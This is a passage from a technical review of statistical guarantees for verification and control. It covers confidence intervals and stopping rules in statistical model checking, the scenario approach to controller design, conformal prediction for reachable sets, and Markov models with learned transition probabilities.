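To see how much this matters in ordinary use, the researchers estimated an expected reward, such as the time a protocol needs to finish, in 44 test cases from a public collection of models. For each case, they simulated 1,000 runs, computed a nominal 95% interval, and repeated this 5,000 times.

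The normal interval's coverage averaged 94.6% and was 90.8% at worst. It was below 95% by a statistically significant margin in ten of the 44 cases, and five of those ten came from a single model of two wireless stations. Measured coverage was below 95% in 31 cases in total, but this is weaker evidence of a shortfall, because a method with a true coverage of exactly 95% would measure below that about half the time.

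The stopping rule did worse. When the tool recomputed the normal interval until its margin was 10% of the value, average coverage was 93.7%. In the worst case it was 72.3%, so the interval missed the true value more than five times as often as the nominal 5%. Budde and colleagues conclude that the unsound methods are wrong much more often than their stated error rates. This is fair for the worst cases, but with a fixed number of runs the average error rate was 5.4% instead of 5%.

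### The price of a sound answer for rewards

A failure probability is easy to bound because each run counts as 0 or 1. For expected rewards, a sound method needs many runs. Hoeffding's inequality requires an upper limit on the reward of a single run, and the margin grows in proportion to that limit. In one test case, a simulated collector needs 5.96 draws on average to complete a set of coupons. After 1,000 runs, the normal interval had a margin of 0.15, while Hoeffding's had a margin of 8.59, larger than the average itself. With a required margin of 10% of the value, Hoeffding's method did not finish within ten minutes in 39 of the 44 cases.

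They recommend an inequality by Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz, which bounds the whole distribution of rewards at once. With 1,000 runs and 95% confidence, the true share of runs with a reward up to any given value differs from the observed share by at most 4.3 percentage points. The highest average consistent with this bound comes from replacing the smallest 4.3% of observed rewards with the upper limit on rewards. The resulting interval is never wider than Hoeffding's and can be half as wide. For the coupon collector, the margin was 4.53, still too large to be of much use.

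If the reward has no known limit, samples alone cannot give an upper bound on its average, because an unseen run could have any reward. Budde and colleagues instead compute a lower bound by setting the largest 4.3% of the observed rewards to zero and averaging the result. In their tests, the gap between this bound and the true value shrank by a factor of 2.6, on average, for each tenfold increase in runs.

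### Remedies

For probabilities, the simplest remedy is to compute in advance how many runs the Clopper-Pearson interval needs in the worst case, and then make exactly that many. A margin of 5% at 90% confidence takes 290 runs, against 600 with Okamoto's formula. A tester who expects rare failures can do better in two steps. The tester uses part of δ for a rough first interval and the rest for a second sample, whose size depends on the worst value inside the first interval. If the first step shows that the failure probability is below 2%, a margin of 1% takes roughly a tenth of the 9,701 runs.

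Jesse Frey's method keeps the repeated checks but makes each one stricter. Frey calculates in advance which confidence level per check gives the right overall coverage. The calculation becomes very hard at sample sizes between about 100 and 1,000.

Kueffner and colleagues use confidence sequences, series of intervals that all contain the true value at the same time with probability at least 1 − δ. A tester can therefore check the interval after every run and stop at any time. A crude way to build such a sequence is to give the first check half of δ, the next a quarter, and so on, so that the total never exceeds δ. Modern versions give narrower intervals because they take into account that each check reuses the data from the one before. Kueffner and colleagues developed theirs for models whose probabilities must be learned from data.

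*Stopping Rules for Monte Carlo Methods* (2025), a review of simulation methods in general, similarly finds that rules relying on the normal approximation tend to have too little coverage in small samples, because an early estimate of the spread can be too low and end the sampling too soon. The review describes a two-stage alternative that corrects for the error in the approximation but needs more runs.

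### Changes since the survey

Budde and colleagues changed the default interval for probabilities in their own tool, modes. The version they used in their experiments still had the corrected Wilson interval. Version 3.1.281 replaced it with Clopper-Pearson and computes the number of runs in advance. *PyDSMC* (2025) introduced a Python tool for testing neural agents. The tool selects the statistical method automatically, so users don't have to know which intervals are sound.

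PRISM's manual lists four methods, including Wald's sequential test and APMC, which uses the Okamoto bound. A PRISM user who wants a guaranteed margin can choose APMC instead of the default.

As of August 2026, UPPAAL's documentation still describes a tool that decides when to stop by repeatedly computing the Clopper-Pearson interval. According to the documentation, a margin of 5% at 95% confidence requires 738 runs with Hoeffding's formula, but at most 411 with UPPAAL's method, and as few as 72 when the probability is close to zero. The documentation also states that the interval should not miss the true value more often than the chosen risk, but the stopping rule does not ensure this. Its reading list includes Frey's paper on the correction. Users can avoid the problem by setting the number of runs in the query, since UPPAAL then computes a single interval at the end.

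*Rigorous Evaluation of Microarchitectural Side-Channels with Statistical Model Checking* (2025), on security leaks in processors, also repeats the mistake. It describes a loop that draws samples until the Clopper-Pearson confidence in a yes-or-no statement reaches a target C, and asserts that the statement then has a confidence of at least C. With a failure limit of 1% and C = 95%, a loop of this kind would stop with the verdict "above 1%" if one of the first five runs failed, or two of the first 35. For a system just under the limit, these two cases alone would produce a false verdict about 8% of the time.

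## Controllers designed from sampled scenarios: how high to set the confidence

In the cases so far, testers drew a random sample to assess a finished system or model. Control engineers also use random samples to design a system. Carè, Campi and Garatti (2026), in *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties*, design a controller for the sideways motion of an aircraft. The controller reads the bank angle and three other quantities, and sets the rudder and the ailerons. The engineers know only a range for each of seven of the aircraft's aerodynamic coefficients.

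The controller should keep the aircraft stable for every combination of coefficients, with the lowest possible score, which combines deviations from steady flight with use of the controls. There are infinitely many combinations, and problems of this kind are usually too hard to solve exactly. Calafiore and Campi (2005), in *Uncertain convex programs*, proposed drawing N combinations at random and choosing the lowest-scoring design that meets the requirements in all of them. Engineers call each sampled combination a scenario and the method the scenario approach. Carè and colleagues drew 2,000 scenarios.

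The violation probability of a design, V, is the chance that a new scenario violates the design's requirements. In the aircraft example, a violation means that the proof of stability and cost does not cover that combination of coefficients, though the aircraft may still fly well. V varies with the sample because the design depends on the sample. Papers in this field write β where this report writes δ, and many use δ for the uncertain quantities.

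### The scenario theorem

Suppose the design has n variables, the numbers that the engineer is free to choose. In 2008 Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, proved that

P^N(V > ε) ≤ Σ (from i = 0 to n − 1) C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N−i).

The right-hand side is the probability that a system with failure probability ε fails at most n − 1 of N tests. The engineer chooses N large enough that this probability is at most δ, and can then claim with confidence 1 − δ that V is at most ε.

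The scenarios must be independent draws from one distribution, which can have any shape and which the engineer need not know. The problem must always have exactly one best solution. The requirements must be convex in the design variables, so if two designs meet them in a scenario, every mixture of the two does as well.

The number of variables matters because it limits how many scenarios can determine the design. With two variables, each scenario rules out part of a plane, and the best remaining point is typically a corner where two boundaries meet. Removing any scenario other than those two doesn't move the point. With n variables, at most n scenarios would change the design if removed individually. *On Repetitive Scenario Design* (Calafiore, 2016) calls these support constraints.

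The design computed from the first N scenarios fails on a new one only if the new one is a support constraint for all N + 1 together. At most n of the N + 1 scenarios are support constraints, and each scenario is equally likely to have come last, so the probability of failure is at most n/(N + 1). This probability is an average over samples, and conformal prediction gives the same kind of guarantee. The theorem adds a bound that holds with high confidence for the sample actually drawn.

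With one variable, the formula reduces to (1 − ε)^N, and a 95/95 guarantee needs 59 scenarios. Two variables need 93 and three need 124, the same numbers as in Wilks's method for reactors. A design with n variables that satisfies all N scenarios therefore has the same guaranteed bound on its failure rate as a fixed design that fails n − 1 of N tests. If exactly n scenarios always determine the design, the formula is exact, so no tighter bound holds for all convex problems.

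### What ε and δ cost

A simpler condition, which is sufficient but asks for more scenarios than necessary, is

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + n).

For ε = 5%, n = 10 and δ = 1%, this is 40 × (4.605 + 10), or 585 scenarios. If δ is one in a billion, the logarithm rises to 20.72 and N to 1,229. Each tenfold cut in δ adds 92 scenarios, while a tenfold cut in ε multiplies N by ten.

| Ceiling on violations, ε | δ = 1% | δ = one in a billion |
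|---|---|---|
| 5% | 585 | 1,229 |
| 0.5% | 5,843 | 12,290 |

The exact formula has the same pattern, with 371 scenarios instead of 585 and 819 instead of 1,229.

The simple condition above requires 3,843 scenarios for ε = 1%, δ = 0.01% and ten variables. Campi and Calafiore, in *Decision making in an uncertain environment*, used an earlier bound that required 12,459 for the same values.

### The case for a negligible δ

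Campi and Calafiore argued that even with their earlier bound, δ plays "a very marginal role" in practice. It appears only inside a logarithm, so an engineer can set it to 10^−10 or even 10^−20 without making N too large. Calafiore reports that values as low as 10^−12 are common, and calls the result "practical certainty". The engineer and the customer can then ignore δ and discuss only ε, which takes many more samples to reduce and directly affects the design.

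A tiny δ also makes the guarantee much easier to interpret. A clean-run test leads to a claim only when the result is good, so all the claims made could be false. A scenario design comes with the same claim whatever the sample, so over many designs at most a fraction δ of the claims are false. When δ is one in a billion, it hardly matters whether anyone reports it separately or merges it into a single risk figure.

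The argument for high confidence is stronger when a controller solves a new scenario problem at every step. A controller that does this once a second solves 31.5 million problems a year. With δ = 1%, the theorem allows an average of up to 315,000 of the resulting designs to exceed the ceiling on violations. With δ at one in a billion, the chance that any design exceeds it in a year is at most about 3%.

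### When confidence is expensive

Higher confidence requires a smaller relative increase in N when there are more variables. With 100 variables and ε = 5%, lowering δ from 1% to one in a billion raises N by 15%, from 4,185 to 4,829. With ten variables, the same change roughly doubles N. A reactor analyst, whose limit is a single number, would need 405 runs to keep the 5% ceiling with δ at one in a billion, instead of the 59 needed for 95% confidence.

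If the number of samples is fixed, higher confidence means a higher ceiling ε on the failure rate. Under the simple condition, 585 scenarios give a ceiling of 5% with δ = 1%, and 10.5% with δ at one in a billion. Samari and colleagues note that each sample should come from a separate, independent run of the system. This is slow, costly and disruptive on physical equipment, so they consider these methods suitable mainly for simulators.

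The number of simulated samples is also limited, because the optimiser must handle all of them at once. Calafiore gives the example of semidefinite programs, which are common in control design and include the aircraft problem. Their constraints are matrix inequalities, and several thousand of these can be too many for the software.

More scenarios also make the design more cautious. For ten variables, the average violation probability is at most 1.7% with 585 scenarios and 0.8% with 1,229. An engineer willing to accept 5% gets a design that fails much less often than that, but each added scenario either raises the design's cost or leaves it unchanged.

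### Doubt about the sampling distribution

Choosing a smaller δ does not protect against drawing the scenarios from the wrong distribution. Carè and colleagues drew each aerodynamic coefficient uniformly from its range, independently of the others. They took this distribution from a textbook on the scenario approach, and real aircraft may not follow it. Campi and Calafiore note that the distribution sometimes describes only the relative importance designers give different cases. The 5% is then a share of the total weight, not a failure rate.

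They also consider a second person who believes in a different distribution, in which no event is more than α times as likely as in the first. For that person, the ceiling rises to αε and δ rises to α^N δ. With α = 1.1 and 1,229 scenarios, α^N is about 10^51, which leaves no confidence at any δ an engineer would plausibly choose. This factor applies only if the second person also thinks the sample came from the second distribution. If a computer drew the scenarios from a known distribution, δ stays the same and only the ceiling changes. If real conditions make events up to three times as likely as in the simulation, a 5% ceiling becomes 15%. If the simulation leaves out cases that do occur, no finite α exists and the guarantee doesn't cover those cases.

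Scenarios taken from real data can have a similar problem. Zieglmeier, Recke and Hudoba de Badyn (2026), in *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control*, describe a controller that predicts a system's output, stores its past prediction errors, and draws scenarios from this store. In simulations of a Boeing 747 and a system of two water tanks, it broke the output limits much less often than the standard version. With enough computing power, an engineer can draw enough scenarios to make δ very small, but this δ covers only the chance of an unlucky draw from the store, not the chance that the stored errors are unrepresentative. The controller also draws the error for each future step separately, so the scenarios will rarely include a gust that lasts several steps. An adaptive version keeps adding new errors to the store, which helps when conditions change.

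### Designing, checking and repeating

When the optimiser is the bottleneck, Calafiore accepts a large δ for each attempt. For ε = 5% and ten variables, δ = 0.4 takes N = 209 scenarios instead of 819. The computer finds the best design for these scenarios and then checks whether its violation probability is above 5%. If it is, the computer draws 209 new scenarios and starts again.

With a perfect check, each round succeeds with probability at least 0.6, so the expected number of rounds is at most 1/0.6, or about 1.67. The chance that 23 rounds all fail is at most 0.4^23, which is less than one in a billion. Shrinking the sample much further could require many more rounds. With 100 scenarios, a round's probability of success could be as low as 2.8%, and the expected number of rounds would then be about 35.

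No perfect check exists in practice, so Calafiore draws fresh scenarios, counts the violations and accepts the design if their share is at most ε′. Earlier checks rejected a design at the first violation. To keep the chance of wrongly accepting a design to one in a billion, that rule requires 405 tests without a violation, and a good design with a violation probability of 2% would pass them all only about three times in 10,000.

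A tolerant check can accept a bad design, and repeating the procedure gives bad designs more chances. Let a be the probability that a round ends with a bad design accepted, and b the probability that it ends with any design accepted, good or bad. The whole procedure then returns a bad design with probability a/b. The engineer can enlarge the test sample until a is small enough. The final confidence depends on the check as well as the design step, so the 0.4 is not the customer's risk.

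*On Repetitive Scenario Design* argues that large test samples are usually acceptable because checking a requirement is easier than optimising over it, and many processors can share the checking. A check that tolerates violations in 4% of its samples, and accepts a design with V = 5% at most once in a billion times, needs about 16,000 samples. The method therefore saves optimisation effort but not samples, so it is of little use when each sample is a physical experiment.

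### Bounds computed after the design

The theorem assumes that as many as n scenarios may determine the design. Often fewer do, and the engineer can count them afterwards. The aircraft problem has n = 18 variables, eight for the controller and ten for the function that proves stability. For 2,000 scenarios and δ = 10^−7, the theorem gives an upper bound of about 2.4% on the failure rate before any data are seen. Only four scenarios determined the solution, which allowed Carè and colleagues to lower the bound to 1.53%.

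An early bound of this kind follows from the clean-run formula. If k scenarios determine the design, the other N − k are in effect clean tests of it, and a design with V above ε would pass them all with probability below (1 − ε)^(N−k). But nobody chose the k scenarios in advance. The engineer must therefore divide δ among all C(N, k) groups of that size, and among the N possible values of k. This gives

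ε = 1 − (δ / (N × C(N, k)))^(1/(N−k)).

For the aircraft, the result is 2.5%, slightly worse than the bound available before the data. The 1.53% comes from a sharper method. Garatti and Campi showed in *On the consistency of the risk evaluation in the scenario approach* (2021) that this method's interval for V closes in on k/N as the sample grows. The early bound does not when k grows in proportion to N. The interval's lower end requires an extra condition, roughly that the scenarios that matter are enough on their own to reproduce the design. A later result extended the upper bound to problems without this condition.

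The 2026 paper applies the same idea to properties that the engineer did not impose during the design. The aircraft controller had a guaranteed cost ceiling of 12.04, and Carè and colleagues asked how often the cost would exceed 80% of that ceiling, or 9.63. In 71 of the 2,000 scenarios, the design failed a stricter condition that guarantees the lower cost. They added these to the four scenarios that determined the design and used the total, 75, in place of k. Without a separate test sample, this guarantees that at most 6.94% of aircraft will exceed the lower cost, with the same one-in-ten-million chance of error.

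This also helps when the real goal is hard to optimise. In one example, a controller for balancing an inverted pendulum was designed by optimising a simpler substitute for the goal. The bound showed that it would miss the goal itself at most about 14% of the time. That bound fell to 2.17% when the requirement was relaxed to let the pendulum take about 75% longer to settle.

Each added claim lowers the confidence that can be guaranteed for all the claims together. Another example bounds the whole distribution of a cost by checking 100 thresholds, each with δ = 10^−7, so the chance that any of the bounds is wrong is at most 10^−5. An engineer who tries several thresholds and reports only the most attractive one also has to add up δ for all of them. With δ = 1% for each of 100 thresholds, the total would be 100% and the guarantee would be worthless, so trying many thresholds requires a much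 smaller δ.

### Guarantees for every case

Even when δ is tiny, the guarantee allows a failure probability of up to ε. Samari and colleagues consider this undesirable in some safety-critical uses, because the design may fail in rare cases that matter greatly. No finite number of scenarios reduces ε to zero without further assumptions.

One such assumption is a limit L (a Lipschitz constant) on how fast a quantity h can change as conditions change, where the requirement is that h stays at or below zero. Suppose every possible condition lies within distance r of a sampled one. If h is at most −Lr at every sampled point, it cannot rise above zero under any possible condition. This guarantee has neither an ε nor a δ when the samples lie on a regular grid, but δ remains when they are random, because they may leave a large gap.

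The engineer can only check the margin after solving the problem, and the check may be inconclusive. The number of grid points also grows exponentially with the number of uncertain quantities. For the aircraft's seven coefficients, the grid needs five values per coefficient, or 5^7 = 78,125 points, to put every combination within a tenth of each coefficient's range of some grid point. Halving that distance takes ten values per coefficient, or ten million points.

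*Worst-Case Violation of Sampled Convex Programs for Optimization with Uncertainty* uses a bound on how often a design fails to derive a bound on how badly it fails. If the requirement changes slowly from case to case, a large violation in one case implies violations in all the cases around it. If those cases together have a probability above ε, a design whose failure rate is at most ε cannot have a violation that large.

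This is weak when there are many uncertain quantities. For seven independent, uniform coefficients, a neighbourhood at the corner of the ranges must extend over 65% of each range to have a probability of 5%. Shrinking the neighbourhood to a tenth of each range would require ε = 10^−7 and hundreds of millions of scenarios.

Mohajerin Esfahani, Sutter and Lygeros (2013), in *Performance Bounds for the Scenario Approach*, use such a bound to show, with confidence 1 − δ, that the sampled design's cost is within a calculable amount of the cost of the best design that works in every case. This does not show that the sampled design itself works in every case. They found no clear connection that would guarantee this, and they give an example that casts doubt on whether one is possible.

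Knowledge of the system's structure can replace most of the sampling. If a system is linear, meaning that its next state is a fixed weighted sum of its current state and inputs, a single noise-free experiment with sufficiently varied inputs can provide everything needed to predict its behaviour. The aircraft has four state variables and two inputs, so the experiment needs at least six time steps. The resulting guarantee has no ε and no δ, but it depends on the system being linear, and noisy measurements require additional assumptions about the noise.

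## Predicted sets of future states: average coverage and coverage with confidence

An autopilot must predict where another ship could be a few seconds later to avoid hitting it. The other ship's reachable set contains every state (position, heading and speed) that it can reach by a given time from a range of starting states and under disturbances such as wind. With a good model, engineers can compute a set that contains all these states. If they can only simulate the ship or record its movements, they sample trajectories and fit a shape, often an ellipsoid, around the end points.

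A failure is a new trajectory that ends outside the shape. As with a scenario design, the violation probability V depends on the sample. The set's coverage is 1 − V.

### Split conformal prediction step by step

Split conformal prediction adjusts the size of a rough shape until its coverage meets a target. The engineer divides the trajectories into a part for fitting and a part for calibration:

1. Fit a shape to the first part. After this only its size can change.
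2. Choose a score that measures how far out an end point lies. For an ellipsoid, the score can be 0 at the centre, 1 on the boundary and 2 at twice that distance.
3. Compute the scores of the n calibration trajectories and sort them from low to high.
4. Choose α, the acceptable average failure rate, and find the score with rank k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
5. Scale the shape so that its boundary lies at that score.

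With 99 calibration runs and α = 5%, k is 95, so the final set leaves out the four runs with the highest scores.

When ranked with the 99 calibration scores, the score of a new run is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so it is one of the lowest 95 with probability 95%. This holds for any distribution of trajectories (ties between scores can only raise the coverage) and for any shape. A badly fitted shape makes the set larger than necessary but doesn't change the coverage. With fewer than 19 calibration runs, a 5% target requires a rank higher than n, and the method can only return the whole space.

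### What the average hides

The 95% coverage is an average over two random draws, the calibration sample and the new run. An engineer usually calibrates once and then uses the same set many times. The coverage of that set may be above or below 95%.

Its distribution follows from the counting argument behind Wilks's limits for reactors. V is greater than ε if at most n − k calibration runs exceed the score that a share ε of all runs exceed, so

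P(V > ε) = Σ (from j = 0 to n − k) C(n, j) ε^j (1 − ε)^(n−j).

The coverage therefore follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), give its variance as α(1 − α)/(n + 2) when (n + 1)(1 − α) is a whole number. For 99 runs and α = 5%, the distribution is Beta(95, 5), with a mean of 95% and a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. In nine out of ten calibrations the coverage lies between 91% and 98%. It is below 95% in 44.5% of calibrations and below 90% in 2.5%.

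More data narrow the spread of coverage but do not make coverage below the target much rarer. With 999 runs the standard deviation falls to 0.7 percentage points, but 48.3% of calibrations still give less than 95% coverage, because the distribution is centred at 95%.

When the calibration sample is small, coverage can fall well below the target. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas, 2026) gives an example with 30 calibration runs and a 90% target, where coverage is below 85% in about 15% of calibrations and below 80% in about 4%.

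Vladimir Vovk, one of the inventors of conformal prediction, showed in 2012 that coverage rarely falls far short of its target. According to *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022), he used a Hoeffding bound. In the textbook's version, the chance that coverage from n runs falls short by Δ or more is at most e^(−2nΔ²). This bound is loose, as it is in statistical model checking. For 99 runs and a shortfall of 5 points or more, it gives 61%, while the Beta distribution gives 2.5%.

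### Coverage with confidence

An engineer who will rely on one set can ask for V to be at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration samples. The required rank is the smallest k for which the sum in the formula above is at most δ. For 99 runs and ε = δ = 5%, the sum is 44.5% at rank 95, 12.2% at rank 97 and 3.9% at rank 98, so the boundary is the second largest score. As in the reactor rule, 59 runs are enough if the engineer uses the largest score.

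Angelopoulos and colleagues describe the change as running the ordinary method at a stricter level α′, which is 2% in the example. The table shows what the added confidence requires for a 5% failure rate and δ = 5%.

| Calibration runs | Rank for a 5% average | Chance that V exceeds 5% at that rank | Rank for 5% with 95% confidence | Average V at that rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 57 | 42.9% | 59 | 1.7% |
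| 99 | 95 | 44.5% | 98 | 2.0% |
| 999 | 950 | 48.3% | 961 | 3.9% |

With few runs, the engineer has to accept a much larger set to gain confidence. With many runs the two ranks nearly agree.

Coverage with confidence also needs a stronger assumption. For average coverage, the calibration runs and the new run only need to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. For coverage with confidence, Angelopoulos and colleagues require independent runs, because the sorted scores settle around their true positions only under that condition. Ramos and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Marques that weakens this requirement. If a long series of future runs is exchangeable with the calibration runs, the share of them inside the set still settles at a value with the same Beta distribution.

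They also work out what happens when the assumptions fail. A change in conditions after calibration shifts the coverage of every possible set, while dependence between calibration runs, as when runs are recorded in clusters, changes the distribution of the threshold. In both cases, the average coverage changes by at most the distance, suitably measured, between the actual distribution of coverage and the Beta distribution.

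### From two numbers to one, and back

Someone who has ε and δ can bound the average failure rate before drawing any data. With probability at least 1 − δ the set fails in at most a share ε of runs. Otherwise, in the worst case, it fails every time. The average of V is therefore at most

(1 − δ) × ε + δ × 1 = ε + δ − εδ.

For ε = δ = 5%, the bound is 9.75%. The set made from 99 runs has a much lower average failure rate, 2%, because an unlucky calibration makes the set somewhat small rather than empty. When δ is one in a billion, the bound is practically ε.

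The 9.75% is the chance of a failure on the next run for someone who has yet to collect the calibration sample. Once the sample is collected, the set is fixed, and so is its V. The average coverage can then differ greatly from the coverage of that particular set. For example, suppose a program ignores all data and returns the whole space with probability 95% and the empty set with probability 5%. Its average coverage is exactly 95%, but a user who receives the empty set knows that every run will fail.

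Real calibrations are less extreme, and the user cannot see which kind of set a calibration has produced. Suppose a company calibrates one set and installs it in a thousand vehicles. If the calibration was unlucky, the set is too small in every vehicle. If each vehicle had its own calibration sample, good and bad sets would mix, and the failure rate across the fleet would be close to the average. The average would then be adequate for the fleet's operator, but with one shared set the operator needs an upper bound on that set's failure rate.

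Markov's inequality converts a bound on the average into a bound that holds with a stated confidence. If V averages at most α, the chance that it exceeds ε is at most α/ε. This bound is usually loose. To guarantee a failure rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence this way, an engineer would need α = 0.25% and at least 399 calibration runs, compared with 59 from the exact formula.

Markov's inequality is more useful where no exact distribution exists. Both kinds of guarantee average over starting conditions, so a set can fail often for ships in a sharp turn and almost never for ships on a straight course. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) combines the average guarantee with Markov's inequality to limit the share of starting conditions that have a high failure rate. With an average failure rate of 5%, at most 10% of starting conditions can have a failure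 rate of 50% or more.

### Conformal sets, scenario designs and held-out tests

The rank formula also follows from scenario optimization. O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, treat the size of the set as the only design variable and each calibration run as a scenario that the set must be large enough to contain. The engineer discards the r scenarios that need the largest sets and takes the smallest size that contains the rest. The average violation probability is then at most (r + 1)/(m + 1) for m scenarios. With 99 scenarios and four discarded, this is 5%, the same as the conformal result. The paper's δ is this average failure rate, not the chance of a false bound. The scenario theorem also bounds the whole distribution of the violation probability V, which gives the coverage guarantee with confidence.

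In a held-out test, the engineer keeps the set fixed and applies Clopper and Pearson's formula to fresh runs to get an upper bound on the failure rate. In conformal prediction, the engineer uses the data to choose the set.

In *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026) compared all three methods on a Duffing oscillator, a standard example of a chaotic system. They fitted ellipsoids to 1,500 sampled end points and set the chance of a false bound (their β) to one in a billion.

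One experiment compared two ways of adjusting the size of a fitted ellipsoid, conformal prediction and discarding scenarios, both with a target failure rate of 5%. The calibration sample had 72,347 runs, a size chosen in advance to keep the conformal coverage within half a percentage point of 95%. The scenario method discarded 3,231 of these runs. The two resulting sets were nearly identical, and both were 2.6 units of volume smaller than the original ellipsoid.

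They then allowed the coverage to vary by five points, which required only 1,047 runs. The scenario method now discarded six runs and reduced the volume by 0.2, while conformal prediction reduced it by 3.2. Dietrich and colleagues conclude that scenario optimisation needs fewer samples than conformal prediction when the user wants a guarantee with confidence.

However, the two sets compared at 1,047 runs have different guarantees. The conformal rank for a 5% average leaves out 51 runs. By the formula above, the resulting set has a 46% chance of failing more than 5% of the time. With a one-in-a-billion chance of error, its failure rate can be bounded only at 10%, compared with 5% for the scenario set. Using the conformal rank for a 5% ceiling at that confidence would give a set much like the scenario one. The scenario set also discards fewer runs than it could, because Dietrich and colleagues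 used a simplified formula that allows only six. The exact formula allows 15 for either method.

### Choosing α after seeing the data

The rank has to be fixed before the calibration sample is drawn, as Paccagnan and colleagues also state. Lin and Bansal (2023) broke this condition in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*. They started with a neural network's estimate of the states from which three simulated vehicles could avoid colliding. They sampled 3,684,118 states from this estimated set, and the vehicles failed to stay safe from 731 of them. They then set α to (k + 1)/(N + 1), where k is the number of failures and N the number of samples, and applied the conformal theorem as if they had chosen α beforehand.

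Coppola and Mazo (2025) identified the error in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, and Dietrich and colleagues repeat the criticism. Coppola and Mazo use an example with two calibration states to explain why a conformal guarantee does not bound the failure rate of a fixed region. The score is 1 for an unsafe state and 0 for a safe one. At the level they consider, the method returns the whole space if both calibration states are unsafe, and the supposedly safe region otherwise.

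Suppose that 60% of states are unsafe. For a ceiling of 50% on the share of states missed, the theorem gives a confidence of at least 25%. The method returns the whole space in 36% of calibrations, and the ceiling then holds trivially. In the other 64% it returns the safe region, which is the region the engineer wanted to certify. That region misses 60% of states, so the ceiling is false every time the method returns it. The theorem is still correct, because the ceiling holds in 36% of calibrations, which is more than 25%.

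Lin and Bansal's final ceilings are still valid despite the criticism, because the formula that turns 731 failures into a ceiling is the same as Clopper and Pearson's, which is valid for a fixed region and a random number of failures. Their claim about averages, that the region is safe with a probability of at least (N − k)/(N + 1), does not hold. Suppose an engineer tests a fixed region with a true failure rate of 5% on 99 runs. With probability 12%, at most two runs fail, and the engineer uses this claim to report a failure rate of at most 3%. Clopper and Pearson's 95% bound for two failures is 6.2%.

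Dietrich and colleagues propose fixing this by requiring the conformal bound to hold for every possible number of failures at once, which means dividing δ by K + 1, where K is the number of calibration runs. They tested the fix on the oscillator over 50 trials.

| Fresh runs | Average ceiling, held-out test | Average ceiling, conformal with divided δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 2.26% | 2.80% |
| 15,000 | 0.73% | 0.84% |

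The difference is a penalty for an engineer who already has the set they want. But the conformal upper bound holds for all ranks simultaneously, so an engineer can look at the scores before deciding how large to make the set. A single held-out test doesn't allow this.

The calibration data can also influence the choice of predictor. In an exercise by Angelopoulos and colleagues, someone has two trained models and keeps the one with the smaller error on the calibration sample. The guarantee of average coverage then no longer holds, although the formula for the threshold is unchanged.

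### Checking rules over a whole trajectory

Krasowski, Dietrich and colleagues (2025), in *pacSTL*, use reachable sets to check rules such as "the drone never rises above 1.5 metres". For each point in time, a program finds the states in the set that are closest to and farthest from breaking the rule, and uses them to compute an interval for the safety margin. If the whole interval is positive, the drone satisfies the rule; if the whole interval is negative, the drone breaks it; otherwise the result is undefined. Any trajectory that stays inside the sets has its margin in the interval, so the ε and δ of the sets also apply to the interval.

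They left conformal methods out of their experiments because the existing ones for reachable sets generally guarantee only average coverage. This limitation matters in their application, where two ships meet. They computed the sets for the other ship once, before the voyage, and then moved and rotated them to wherever that ship was, so an unlucky sample would have affected every encounter. They therefore checked the sets with 1,500 held-out runs, allowing a one-in-a-billion chance that the resulting upper bound on the failure rate was false.

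A user also has to decide whether the guarantee should cover a single moment or a whole trajectory. For the ship, the bound on the failure rate was between 2.63% and 3.46% at single points in time, but 4.12% for the whole trajectory, which fails if it leaves the sets at any point. For a simulated drone over five seconds, the bound was 5.33% to 8.46% at single points and 9.12% for the whole trajectory. Adding up the bounds for single points also gives a bound for the whole flight, but with 20 time steps the sum exceeds 100%. Testing whole trajectories avoids this, because a trajectory that leaves the sets at several points counts as only one failure.

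The choice of δ raises the ceiling on the failure rate. A ceiling of 9.12% corresponds to about 75 failures in the 1,500 runs, or 5%. At 95% confidence, the same count would give a ceiling of about 6%.

Krasowski and colleagues also applied the test directly to the safety margin, without sets. For the drone, this narrowed the interval from 0.035–0.131 to 0.063–0.120 and lowered the ceiling from 9.12% to 2.22%. It took 6.6 seconds instead of 0.4, mostly to generate samples, and a new rule would need new samples. The direct test is clearly better for a single rule that will not change. The sets are better, despite their higher ceiling, when the rules change during operation, as they do when ships meet.

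The 9.12% ceiling on the chance that a flight leaves the sets is also a very loose ceiling on the chance that the rule's margin leaves the wider interval. The researchers simulated another 150,000 drone flights, and the margin stayed inside that interval in every one. By the clean-run formula, this supports a ceiling of 0.014% at the same one-in-a-billion chance of error. The 9.12% applies to all flights that leave the sets, including those whose margin stays inside the interval.

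## Model checking with learned transition probabilities: adding and nesting guarantees

The sets for ships and drones came from sampled trajectories. An engineer can also sample single steps, estimate how likely each one is, and use the estimates to calculate how whole runs are likely to end. Each estimate has its own chance of being wrong, and the engineer has to account for all these chances in one guarantee.

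The usual model is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a choice of actions in each state, and a probability for every result of an action. *PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models* (Chi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cloud service that recovers from faults. The service admits a request with probability 70%, and otherwise the request fails. The operator then chooses between two actions. A local repair succeeds with probability 40%, sends the request back to the start with probability 42%, and fails with probability 18%. Moving the request to a backup machine has the same three results, with probabilities 42%, 12% and 46%.

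If x is the chance of eventual success with repairs, then x = 0.7 × (0.4 + 0.42x), so x is 39.7%. With the backup machine the chance is 32.1%, so the operator should repair. This conclusion is certain if the eight probabilities in the model are known, but in practice engineers often have to learn them by trying the actions and counting the results.

### An interval for each transition

*PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) gave the first practical method with a guarantee for such models with runs of any length. An earlier method needed about 10^338 simulated steps before its first update on a model with 272 states.

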